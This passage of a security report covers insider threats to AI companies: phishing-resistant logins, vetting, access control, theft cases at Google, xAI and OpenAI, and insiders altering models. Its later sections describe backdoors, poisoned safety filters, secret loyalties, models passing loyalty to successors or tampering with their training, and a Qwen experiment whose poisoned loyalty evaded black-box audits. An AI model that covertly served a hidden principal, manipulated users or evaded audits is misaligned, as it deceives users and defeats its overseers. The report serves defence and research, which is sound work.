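5. The site verifies the signature with the stored public key and checks that the challenge and domain are its own.

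Suppose the employee opens a perfect copy of the page at examp1e.com, with a digit in place of a letter. The device has no key for that domain, so the login stops at step 4, and even a completely deceived employee has no credential to give the attacker. Relaying a real challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker, because the browser still reports the false domain.

A one-time code lacks this protection because a person can read it and type it into any site. The attacker's page forwards the password and code to the real site before the code expires. Codes from an app and codes sent by text message both fail this way.

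### What passkeys leave open

After a successful login, the site gives the browser a session token so that the user needn't sign in again for every page. Malware on the computer can copy the token, and the attacker may then use the account without the passkey. Saayman had two-factor login on, according to Techzine's *Maintainer geïnfiltreerd Axios-project deelt post-mortem*, but it didn't help once the attackers controlled his machine. Short sessions limit how long a stolen token works, and some systems tie the token to one device. Requiring a touch of a hardware key before each release protects better, though malware can wait until the owner expects to touch the key. Staff who handle weights or publish software need a separate computer for that work, one they don't use for calls with strangers.

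Account recovery can undo these protections. If the help desk will register a new passkey after a phone call, an attacker can gain access by impersonating an employee. Many sites also still accept an older login method, so a fake login page can claim that passkeys are unavailable and ask for a password and code. A company that adopts passkeys should switch off these alternatives for sensitive accounts, give each person a second hardware key, and keep recovery codes offline, as the Linux Foundation's alert advises.

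The third gap is that employees can grant access to a malicious application. An outside calendar or note-taking tool may ask for permission to read an employee's files. The employee signs in on the genuine site, where the passkey works, and clicks "allow". The site then issues the application its own token, which may keep working after a password change. Administrators can block this by letting staff connect only approved applications, and they should review old permissions as well as new requests.

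The false certificate in the OpenSSF warning poses a rarer threat. A browser relies on certificates to tell whether it has reached the real domain. If an employee installs the attacker's certificate and the attacker can redirect the traffic, the browser may accept an impostor site at the correct address, and the passkey will then sign the login request. Companies should therefore prevent employees from adding trusted certificates to their work laptops.

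### Call-back checks

Some requests go directly to a person who can grant them, without involving a login system. OpenSSF advises confirming unusual requests through a separate channel that is already known. The requester must not supply the phone number, the link or the colleague who will vouch for them.

| Request | Check before acting | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment or new bank details | Call a number recorded before the request arrived, then get a second approval | An attacker may have changed the recorded number earlier |
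| New password or login device | End the call and ring the number in the staff directory; if the phone is lost, have a manager identify the person face to face | An attacker may control the phone number, or the manager may vouch without looking |
| Software or model release | A second person asks the publisher by voice, on another device, and compares the release with the reviewed code | The publisher may be the attacker |

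Delaying resets and notifying every address and device already on the account gives the real owner a chance to object. People with access to model weights should collect a replacement key in person. The checks also have to apply to executives. A support worker who expects a reprimand for making the chief executive wait will skip the call, so an impostor will pose as the chief executive.

In the axios case, a colleague checking a release with Saayman would have reached him by phone, but a message to his GitHub account would have gone to the attackers, who were already deleting warnings there. Whoever checks a release also needs the authority to stop it, which the axios collaborator did not have.

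The phone call would not have caught the XZ Utils backdoor, because Tan would have confirmed that the release was intended. Comparing the published package with the public source code had a better chance, since only the package contained the malicious build script. But the script was easy to overlook because, as Cox points out, maintainers routinely add harmless files of the same kind when they package a release. A reviewer would have had to read the script and compare it with the usual version.

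## Preventing and detecting theft by people with access

Call-back checks confirm that a request comes from the real employee, which is no help when that employee is the thief. An employer can still turn away a false applicant, limit what any one person can copy, watch for copying, and look again when someone leaves. (Staff who alter a model instead of copying it call for other controls, mainly over who can approve changes.)

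### Checking who is applying

Some applicants for remote jobs use false identities. In the best-known scheme, North Korean IT workers apply under stolen or borrowed identities. A helper in the employer's country receives the company laptop and keeps it online, so the worker seems to log in from a local address. The scheme mainly earns salaries for the North Korean government, but the worker also gets whatever access the job provides.

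KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired one of these impostors as a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because it covered the real person whose identity he was using. Security staff caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. An impostor who had started work without loading malware would probably have gone undetected for longer.

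Before running a background check, an employer has to match the applicant's face to their identity documents and confirm that the same person will do the work.

1. At each interview, the recruiter asks the applicant to show photo identification on camera, and keeps a picture until the person has started work.
2. The recruiter contacts former employers and universities through details on their own websites, not the ones on the application.
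3. The new employee collects the laptop in person from someone who compares the face with the document and the interview pictures.
4. For the first few weeks the employee gets no access to weights or unreleased research, while the security team looks for remote-control software and logins from unexpected places.

Software can fake a face on a video call, so the in-person meeting in step 3 matters most. Flying in a remote hire costs little compared with a researcher's salary. Contractors who will have the same access need the same meeting, because an agency may send a different worker from the one who was interviewed.

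### What vetting can find

Once an employer has confirmed who a person is, it vets them by checking for reasons not to trust them with sensitive access. The checks usually cover past jobs, qualifications, outside work, financial interests and, where the law allows, criminal records. Companies cannot search intelligence files, which is one reason to involve the state. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting for sensitive AI access among the priorities for cooperation between governments and companies, though not among the ten most important.

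Checks at hiring would probably have done little to prevent the best-documented theft from an AI developer. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for three years when he began copying its files, and he joined one outside company and founded another after that, so no check in 2019 could have found those ties. An employer can ask again every year about outside jobs, investments and business talks, and treat a false answer as a breach in itself. A determined thief will lie, but many conflicts of interest start with someone who hasn't yet decided to do anything wrong and may be relieved to settle the matter with a manager.

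### Granting and reviewing access

RAND's advice to cut the number of people with access to model weights depends on routine administration. Under least privilege, a new employee starts with no sensitive access and requests each permission for a stated task. The person responsible for the asset decides whether to grant it, since the employee's manager mostly wants the work done. The permission expires on a set date unless someone renews it. Engineers also need a way to get emergency access at night, and a second person should review each use the next morning.

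Permissions pile up when people change roles within a company. Suppose an engineer works on training data, moves to the training team and then joins a product team. Each new manager requests more access, and nobody cancels the old access. After two moves the engineer can read more than almost anyone in the company, though every permission was proper when granted. It is safer to cancel all access at each move and grant only what the new role needs, with a short overlap for handing over work.

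Many companies also ask managers to confirm their team's permissions every few months. A manager with a list of eighty unfamiliar entries will tend to approve them all. The review is more useful if the list shows when the employee last used each permission, and if permissions unused for, say, ninety days lapse automatically.

Limiting people's access to what their jobs require (least privilege) reduces what they can steal, but they can still steal what they need for work. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) states that Google had already restricted the documents Ding took to people whose duties related to them. According to the indictment, his work included software for graphics chips (GPUs), but two of the four counts concern designs for Google's own TPU chips. This suggests that Google interpreted job-related access broadly, though his duties may have been wider than the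 indictment describes. Google called him a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024).

### OpenAI's shared code repository

Compartmentalisation applies the same principle to whole projects. A November 2026 Reuters report, republished by NDTV, describes the opposite at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it kept most of its code in a single repository, and that anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, including sensitive ones. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

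Keeping code in a single repository lets engineers find and reuse each other's work, and fix a fault everywhere at once. OpenAI's repository was also dense and complicated, which may once have deterred thieves. AI agents can now search a repository that large quickly, so its size protects it less than before.

OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain all its code, and doesn't contain the critical details of its models or their weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources also said the company has restricted access to sensitive work. These accounts can all be true, since the sources were partly describing the past. How much a thief could learn from the code that stayed shared is still in dispute, and outsiders cannot settle it.

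The shared repository also makes theft easier for outsiders, because where everyone can read everything, an attacker can take over whichever account is easiest to break into. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and gained access to internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI said it had thanked the researchers and taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

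A company that wants to divide such a repository can leave common tools shared and move training methods, model designs and data mixtures into restricted repositories. Documents and chat channels need the same restrictions, or staff will still be able to read the restricted information there. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, so those details were evidently available to all staff.

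Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a tense competition. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions are evidence that its programme works. One of Reuters' sources said the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. That suggests the company is now more willing to give up speed for security, though it isn't clear from the move how much internal access has narrowed.

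### Linwei Ding: files copied over a year

Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to the indictment. He copied text into a notes application and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI computing clusters. He did not tell Google about either company.

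On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a different personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement on 8 December that he had deleted all copies, and resigned on 26 December. When Google then learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, it cut off his access and searched its records of his network activity. It found the earlier uploads only then, about nineteen months after the first one.

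In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that nothing showed he intended to use them for his start-up or for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

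Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August but let the theft convictions stand. Espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign state, or knowledge that the act will do so, and the judge found too little evidence of either (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). By October Ding was appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the US government had imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

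### Xuechen Li: alleged copying before a move to a rival

Xuechen Li joined xAI in early 2024 as one of about twenty engineers working on its Grok model, and had broad access to its confidential information. xAI, now his former employer, accuses him in a civil suit (*Complaint*, 2025) of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful access to computer data, and fraud.

According to xAI, Li sold about $7 million of company shares in the summer of 2025 and received the last of the money on 25 July. The company alleges that on the same day he copied confidential documents from his work laptop to at least one personal system. He resigned on 28 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) adds that he signed a document, which xAI calls false, saying he had returned company property and deleted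 any copies.

xAI says it found the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs. It also says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten note and in meetings that his criminal lawyer attended, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li did not respond to either publication's request for comment. A judge granted a temporary restraining order against him, with modifications, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). An order of this kind preserves the position while a case continues and doesn't decide whether the allegations are true. It is unclear where the suit stands now.

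xAI also sued OpenAI, separately. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for the second time in June 2026, holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Her ruling left open whether Li took anything. Employers on the receiving end can protect themselves by telling new staff, in writing and before their first day, to bring no files with them.

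### Abdulrahman Alfozan: an alleged recorder in a meeting room

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he hid a recorder in an executive conference room. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) describes it as a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and a memory card. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a port on the back of the television. ABC Color's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September and later found another device in his bag. Agents arrested him on 9 October, by most accounts, and OpenAI dismissed him.

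Investigators say one of his devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them from meetings at OpenAI. Antena 3, summarising the Financial Times, puts the total at more than 160 hours, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also allege that he photographed a confidential document about a deal and used internal AI tools to search for information about OpenAI's dealings with Saudi officials. They say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company.

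A former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI has said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data, according to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026). His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and say the government has offered no proof that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

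In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing the following week, on 24 November, one of the prosecutors said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond at the same hearing and said there was "no spy story" at present. The release conditions include a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. One of the engineer's lawyers, David Rizk, said he expected most or all of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

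### What gave them away

| | Ding, Google | Li, xAI (alleged) | Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents on chips and data-centre software | Broad access as an early engineer | Offices, internal documents, internal AI tools |
| Method | Uploads to a personal cloud account | Copying from a work laptop to a personal system | Hidden recorder, photographs, searches |
| Possible warning signs | Undisclosed outside roles, a long stay in China, a colleague scanning his badge | Share sales, then a sudden resignation to join a rival | Repeated questions about Saudi meetings, talks about an outside venture |
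| Discovery | Alert on later uploads, then a search of old records | Routine review of logs | Routine check of the room |
| Time from first known act to discovery | About 19 months | 17 days | 2 days after the recorder's installation |
| Legal position | Convicted of theft; appealing | Civil suit; interim order in September 2025 | Pleaded not guilty; trial set for January 2027 |

Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If they are right, OpenAI took longer than two days to detect the recording, and most of it had already happened when staff found the device.

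The warning signs would have been much less clear at the time, because many engineers sell shares, spend months abroad with family or talk to a rival about a job. But when Google's investigator spoke to Ding in December, the company's records already contained evidence of his earlier uploads, and nobody seems to have searched those records until three weeks later. An alert about one copied file should lead immediately to a search for everything else that person has copied, before anyone accepts an explanation.

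These are also cases that an employer discovered and made public, so they can't show how many thefts went unnoticed or were settled quietly.

### When someone leaves

On the day someone resigns, the employer should cancel any access the person doesn't need to hand over their work, starting with model weights, unreleased research and the right to publish software. It should also preserve records of the person's activity, which may otherwise expire under ordinary retention rules before an investigation begins. If the employer is dismissing someone, it should cut their access before or during the meeting where it tells them.

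On an employee's last day, an administrator closes their accounts and collects their equipment. But closing an account may not end open sessions, cancel tokens the employee gave to programs, or remove the employee from an outside service with its own login. The team also has to change any passwords the employee shared with others. A second person can then test a few of the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

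Ding and Li both allegedly copied files before resigning, so the employer also has to review past activity when someone resigns. A review of the previous thirty days would have covered the copying that xAI alleges against Li. Ding's main uploads ended nearly eight months before he resigned, so a ninety-day review would have found only his December uploads. For people with the most sensitive access, the review should go back as far as the records do.

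A signed statement that files have been deleted is weak protection. According to the Justice Department, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had signed a statement saying he had destroyed every copy. By then the files were in an account that Google didn't control. Such a statement may help the employer in court if it proves false, but it isn't a good reason to close an investigation.

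### Monitoring downloads, searches and rooms

Monitoring software usually compares what someone downloads with their past downloads and those of colleagues in similar jobs. The destination often matters more than the amount. An engineer may have good reasons to copy thousands of files to a new work server, but few to send even ten to a personal account. Software that compares the text of documents is more likely to recognise a copy converted to another format than software that looks at file names or types.

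Google also compared the location of each login with the door where the employee's badge had been scanned. Ding had another employee, reportedly an intern, scan his badge while Ding was in China. A badge record shows only where the badge was, so investigators had to check camera footage to learn who was carrying it.

Searches through internal AI tools are harder to monitor. Prosecutors say Alfozan repeatedly asked Codex, OpenAI's coding and productivity tool, about the company's meetings with Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. In one case he allegedly asked for any internal context about a meeting, such as Slack messages. An employee can get a short summary this way without downloading or opening a file, so an alarm for unusual downloads wouldn't go off.

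Such a tool should be able to read only what the person asking could open directly. That rule is not enough, because staff often have permission to read far more than they could find by hand, and the tool finds it for them. The company should therefore record each question and the documents the tool used to answer it, and treat a restricted document in an answer as if the person had opened it. Prosecutors used Alfozan's queries, so records of them survived. It is not publicly known whether anyone noticed the queries before the recorder was found.

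Meeting rooms need physical checks because a scan for radio signals can miss a recorder that only saves to a memory card. Someone has to look behind screens and under tables, at irregular times. Facilities staff can also block unused ports on televisions, keep a photograph of each room's correct cabling, and treat any unfamiliar device as an incident. These measures are well suited to a device like the alleged OpenAI recorder, and they don't require monitoring particular people.

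Some companies also plant decoys, such as a convincing document about a project that doesn't exist. Nobody needs the decoy for their work, so an attempt to copy it is more suspicious than an unusual download. Employees will still occasionally open decoys out of curiosity or by mistake, and an AI search tool may open one without the user choosing it.

### Why most alerts point at innocent people

Even good monitoring produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom 5 are thieves. Its monitoring flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. The expected numbers are:

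Thieves flagged: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

Innocent people flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 ≈ 50

About 4.5 of the 54 alerts are correct, or 8%. A manager who hears that the system is "90% accurate" may assume that a flagged employee is probably guilty, but eleven out of twelve flagged employees have done nothing wrong. If the company has only one thief, fewer than 2% of alerts are correct.

All the figures are invented. The 1% false-alarm rate matters most, because cutting it to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to about 47%, while improving detection from 90% to 100% would barely change that share. If the 1% rate applies each month, investigators face about 600 false alarms a year.

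A second check can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the monitoring. If investigators applied such a check, with the same error rates, to the 54 people, they would be left with about 4 thieves and an average of 0.5 innocent people. But real tests tend to make the same mistakes. An engineer who has just changed teams will download more than usual and also open unfamiliar repositories, so two alarms about that engineer may have a single innocent cause. Investigators would learn more from asking the new manager what the engineer is working on than from another behavioural score.

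Concentrating on moments when theft is more likely also helps. Suppose 500 people leave each year, including 4 of the 5 thieves. Reviewing only the leavers, with the same error rates, would flag 3.6 thieves and about 5 innocent people, so about 42% of the alerts would be correct. The company would miss the thief who stays, so it would still need to do some monitoring of everyone else.

The response to an alert should depend on these numbers. The first steps should be tolerable to an innocent person, such as checking work assignments and searching existing records without telling the person's colleagues. Suspending someone or seizing their devices should wait for more evidence, unless model weights are leaving the organization at that moment.

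### Suspicion by nationality

Foreign governments recruit and pressure their own citizens abroad, especially those with family at home, and some security staff conclude that employers should watch certain nationalities more closely. Base rates are a good way to test that conclusion. Suppose a hypothetical company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom are thieves, and that a suspected group includes 1,000 of the staff and 3 of the thieves. A member of the group is then six times as likely to be a thief as anyone else. Yet 997 of the group's 1,000 members are innocent, and a company that watched only that group would miss the other two thieves.

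A defender of the practice might argue that nationality should only affect how seriously investigators take other evidence. With the same invented numbers, about 21% of alerts about members of the group would be right, compared with 4% for everyone else. But this result depends on the assumed sixfold difference. Known cases are a poor way to estimate that difference, because investigators who look harder at one group will find more thieves there. A foreign service that learns of the policy can also recruit someone outside the group.

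The three cases give the policy little support. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010, and the judge found insufficient evidence that he knew or intended that his thefts would benefit the Chinese government. Li is a Chinese national, but xAI says he was leaving for another American company. Alfozan was reportedly OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so watching every Saudi would have taken almost no effort, but without hindsight the company would have had to watch people from every country it thought might send a spy.

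Undisclosed outside jobs, unexplained copying and questions unrelated to a person's work are better reasons for suspicion than national origin, and an employer can apply them to everyone. American law generally forbids employers to treat staff differently because of their national origin, although export rules can require a licence before certain foreign nationals see controlled technology. A company subject to these rules should restrict access only to that technology, and tell the people affected that the law requires it.

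### Surveillance and trust

Monitoring can make employees less willing to report mistakes, ask awkward questions or stay at the company. Their questions to an AI assistant are particularly revealing, since they ask about illnesses, grievances and other jobs as well as code. Employees who expect a manager to read these questions will move to private tools, which the company can't monitor.

Some of the harm from monitoring staff comes from how a company does it. The company can reduce this harm by recording access to a small number of valuable assets in detail and not recording most ordinary activity. It can tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may read them. It can also require two people to approve any search of an individual's messages. It should bar managers from using security records to judge performance. Data-protection law in Britain and the European Union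 already requires employers to justify monitoring and keep it proportionate.

The same controls should apply to the security team, because its members can read everyone else's records and know which alarms exist. A system that they cannot edit should log what they look at.

Keeping alarm triggers secret conflicts with being open with staff. Publishing exact thresholds would help a thief stay below them. Telling staff that the company logs every download from a repository doesn't have this drawback, and it may deter someone who is only tempted to steal.

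### Secrecy and employees who report dangers

Confidentiality agreements, compartmentalization and access logs can all silence people who have found something dangerous. Agreements make them afraid to speak, compartmentalization leaves fewer people who know enough to object, and logs may identify whoever opened the relevant document before a press story appeared.

A company that treats staff who raise security concerns as likely leakers loses its best source of information about its own weaknesses. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI staff had warned leaders and the board about weak controls since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later shared it with some board members.

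American trade-secret law gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreement with an employee can lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues that employee. California's SB 53 added whistleblower protections at large AI companies (Cybernews, *OpenAI hounds AI safety advocate over alleged link to Elon Musk*, 2025). But a dangerous practice may be legal, so the trade-secret immunity may not cover reporting it, and immunity does little to reassure someone who fears losing their job.

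A company can also let staff report concerns to somebody outside the management line, such as a board member or an independent lawyer, who is cleared to see restricted material. Investigators should not be able to use access logs to identify who made a protected report. Each compartment that contains dangerous work should include at least one safety reviewer who doesn't answer to the project's leader. Giving these additional people access to secrets slightly raises the risk of theft, but without them, project leaders could hide dangers from everyone able to intervene.

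## Preventing insiders from altering models

An insider who alters a model doesn't have to take anything out of the company, so monitoring for copied files won't catch them. The change may also look like normal work, because researchers and engineers edit data, code and settings every day. The company therefore has to control the places where changes take effect.

### Where an insider can make a change

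A reward signal is the score that a person or program gives a model's answer during training, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a company gives a deployed model before any user writes to it.

| Target | Access needed | Reach | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Permission to edit a dataset, or a job writing or labelling examples | Every model that trains on the data | Dataset versions and edit logs, if the company keeps them |
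| Training code | Permission to change the shared code, or the copy installed on the computing cluster | Every training run that uses the code | Code history, but often nothing for an edit made on the cluster |
| Reward signals | Permission to edit the scoring program, or a job rating answers | Whatever behaviour the scores encourage | Score logs and versions of the program |
| Saved weights | Permission to write to the model store | Every product that loads the file | A changed hash and a storage log entry |
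| System prompt | Permission to change the live service's settings | Every conversation from then on, until someone reverses it | Settings history, and odd answers that users notice |
| Safety filters | Permission to edit, retrain or switch off the filter | All traffic through the filter, though the model stays the same | Settings history and a change in how much the filter blocks |

A company can restore an altered system prompt in minutes, but the effects of altered training data are much harder to undo, because Reese and colleagues found that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure the model is clean. The safest remedy is to retrain from weights saved before the change, which requires knowing when the change happened.

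Safety filters are often models themselves, so an insider can poison them too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter. This weakened the filter slightly, but not enough for testers who attacked it to notice.

### ByteDance: an intern accused of sabotage

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial models or online services. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage involved more than 8,000 graphics chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration.

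Chinese media reported the next month that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company alleged that he tampered with code because he was unhappy with how his team shared out resources. He reportedly denied it and blamed other interns. It is unclear whether the court has ruled.

An anonymous GitHub page that claimed to speak for the affected colleagues alleged that he had altered the cluster's copy of PyTorch, the software that ran the training, and had stopped colleagues' jobs at random. It also alleged that he attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and adjusted his attack to what he heard. ByteDance's statement did not confirm any of this.

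The dismissal is established, but the claims about the sabotage, its motive and its cost come only from ByteDance or anonymous posts. If the anonymous account is right, he edited the installed copy of the shared code, so reviewing changes to the shared code would not have helped. Comparing the hash of the installed software with that of an approved version before each run would have been more likely to catch the edit. Large training runs also often fail for innocent reasons, so colleagues can mistake sabotage for a bug and spend weeks looking for it. A team that suspects sabotage should move the investigation to a few people who don't share the cluster's ordinary permissions.

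### Grok: two unauthorised prompt changes

In February 2025, users got Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to display its system prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, and that xAI had since removed it.

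On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, circumventing the company's review process. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

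Many users saw the strange answers, and xAI confirmed the February instruction, so both are established. xAI also claims that no senior person approved either change, but outsiders can't check this because the company did not publish a log showing who made the changes. By xAI's own account, someone could still get past its review three months after the first incident.

Both changes were crude, so users noticed them. A prompt that slightly softened criticism of one person might have lasted much longer. Publishing the prompt helps only if the live service uses the published version, which an outside auditor could check by comparing hashes.

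In a third episode, in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged this as unintended behaviour that came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can come to favour someone without tampering, so its behaviour alone is weak evidence that an insider is responsible.

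### How secret loyalties differ from backdoors

A secret loyalty has to be deliberate, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The actor it serves, called the principal, could be a state, a company or one executive. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody intended Grok 4's behaviour, so it would not qualify as a secret loyalty.

An ordinary backdoor makes a model take one fixed action in response to a trigger, such as inserting a certain security flaw whenever a certain phrase appears. A model with a secret loyalty may instead look for opportunities in every conversation, without waiting for a trigger, and choose for itself what would most help its principal, the person or group it secretly serves. It would help its principal in different ways when reviewing a contract, writing code or briefing a minister.

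Banerjee and Aarne argue that an attacker may use the same poisoning method to give a weak model a simple bias or a stronger one the ability to plan and to hide what it is doing. In their view, the difference lies mainly in how capable the model is. They judged in 2026 that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf, but might be able to in the near future.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis of how a small group might seize power with AI, warns that loyal systems could also pass their loyalty on to later generations. A loyal model would have the opportunity to do this if developers used it to write training examples or code for its successor.

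### Who could install one

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skill and a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely, though terrorist groups would mostly have to rely on crude poisoning of public data. Criminals who want money have easier ways to get it, such as stealing the weights. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents with goals their developers didn't intend, which might tamper with the training of their successors. All these ratings are qualitative judgements.

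A state that wants to install a sophisticated loyalty in a model has good reason to recruit an insider who can edit the post-training data, because planting web pages for a crawler to collect may be too imprecise. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have covert insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

At least one developer accepts that it could not reliably stop a sophisticated insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards. Anthropic wrote that defending against them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

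The law may deter alteration less than theft. American espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As far as Banerjee and Aarne know, no court has tested whether that act covers employees who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

Senior executives are a special case because they can override controls and influence the internal review that is supposed to catch them. They may also be the people the altered model is loyal to. A chief executive with a loyal model in wide use could quietly influence public debate or government policy. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel, because its cars ran software that lowered emissions during official tests. These cases show that companies can hide serious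 wrongdoing for years, but we can't infer from them how likely an executive at an AI company is to tamper with a model.

### Experiments that installed and looked for loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician. The model was meant to encourage users who already held extreme views to act on them, even violently, when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant. The training set contained 60,237 invented conversations. Some were counterexamples in which the model refused because the user held different views or the conversation involved a different politician.

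All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the 200 test conversations that should have activated it. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else.

The researchers then audited the models as an outsider would, without looking at the weights. For example, they asked about loyalties directly, or wrote the first words of an answer and let the model continue. Five such techniques found nothing when the auditor knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when the auditor also knew which user views activated it. Once the auditor knew which politician the model was loyal to, the techniques succeeded between 0% and 17% of the time. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

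An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating views got the model to show the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its attempts. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of attempts before any loyalty training, so an auditor needs an untampered model for comparison. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible trigger, but concede that this quickly becomes too expensive. Testing 100 principals with 50 triggers each, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 100,000 conversations.

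Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the poisoned data with ordinary conversations and had another model rate 100 random samples for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three highest-rated samples was poisoned, and a model trained on that mixture still showed the loyalty 55.5% of the time. A reviewer who read those three samples would have had reason to investigate. But the poisoned conversations were relatively conspicuous because they openly encouraged extreme action. Banerjee and Aarne describe a newer method, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples evaded detection by a model that had exact details of how the attack worked.

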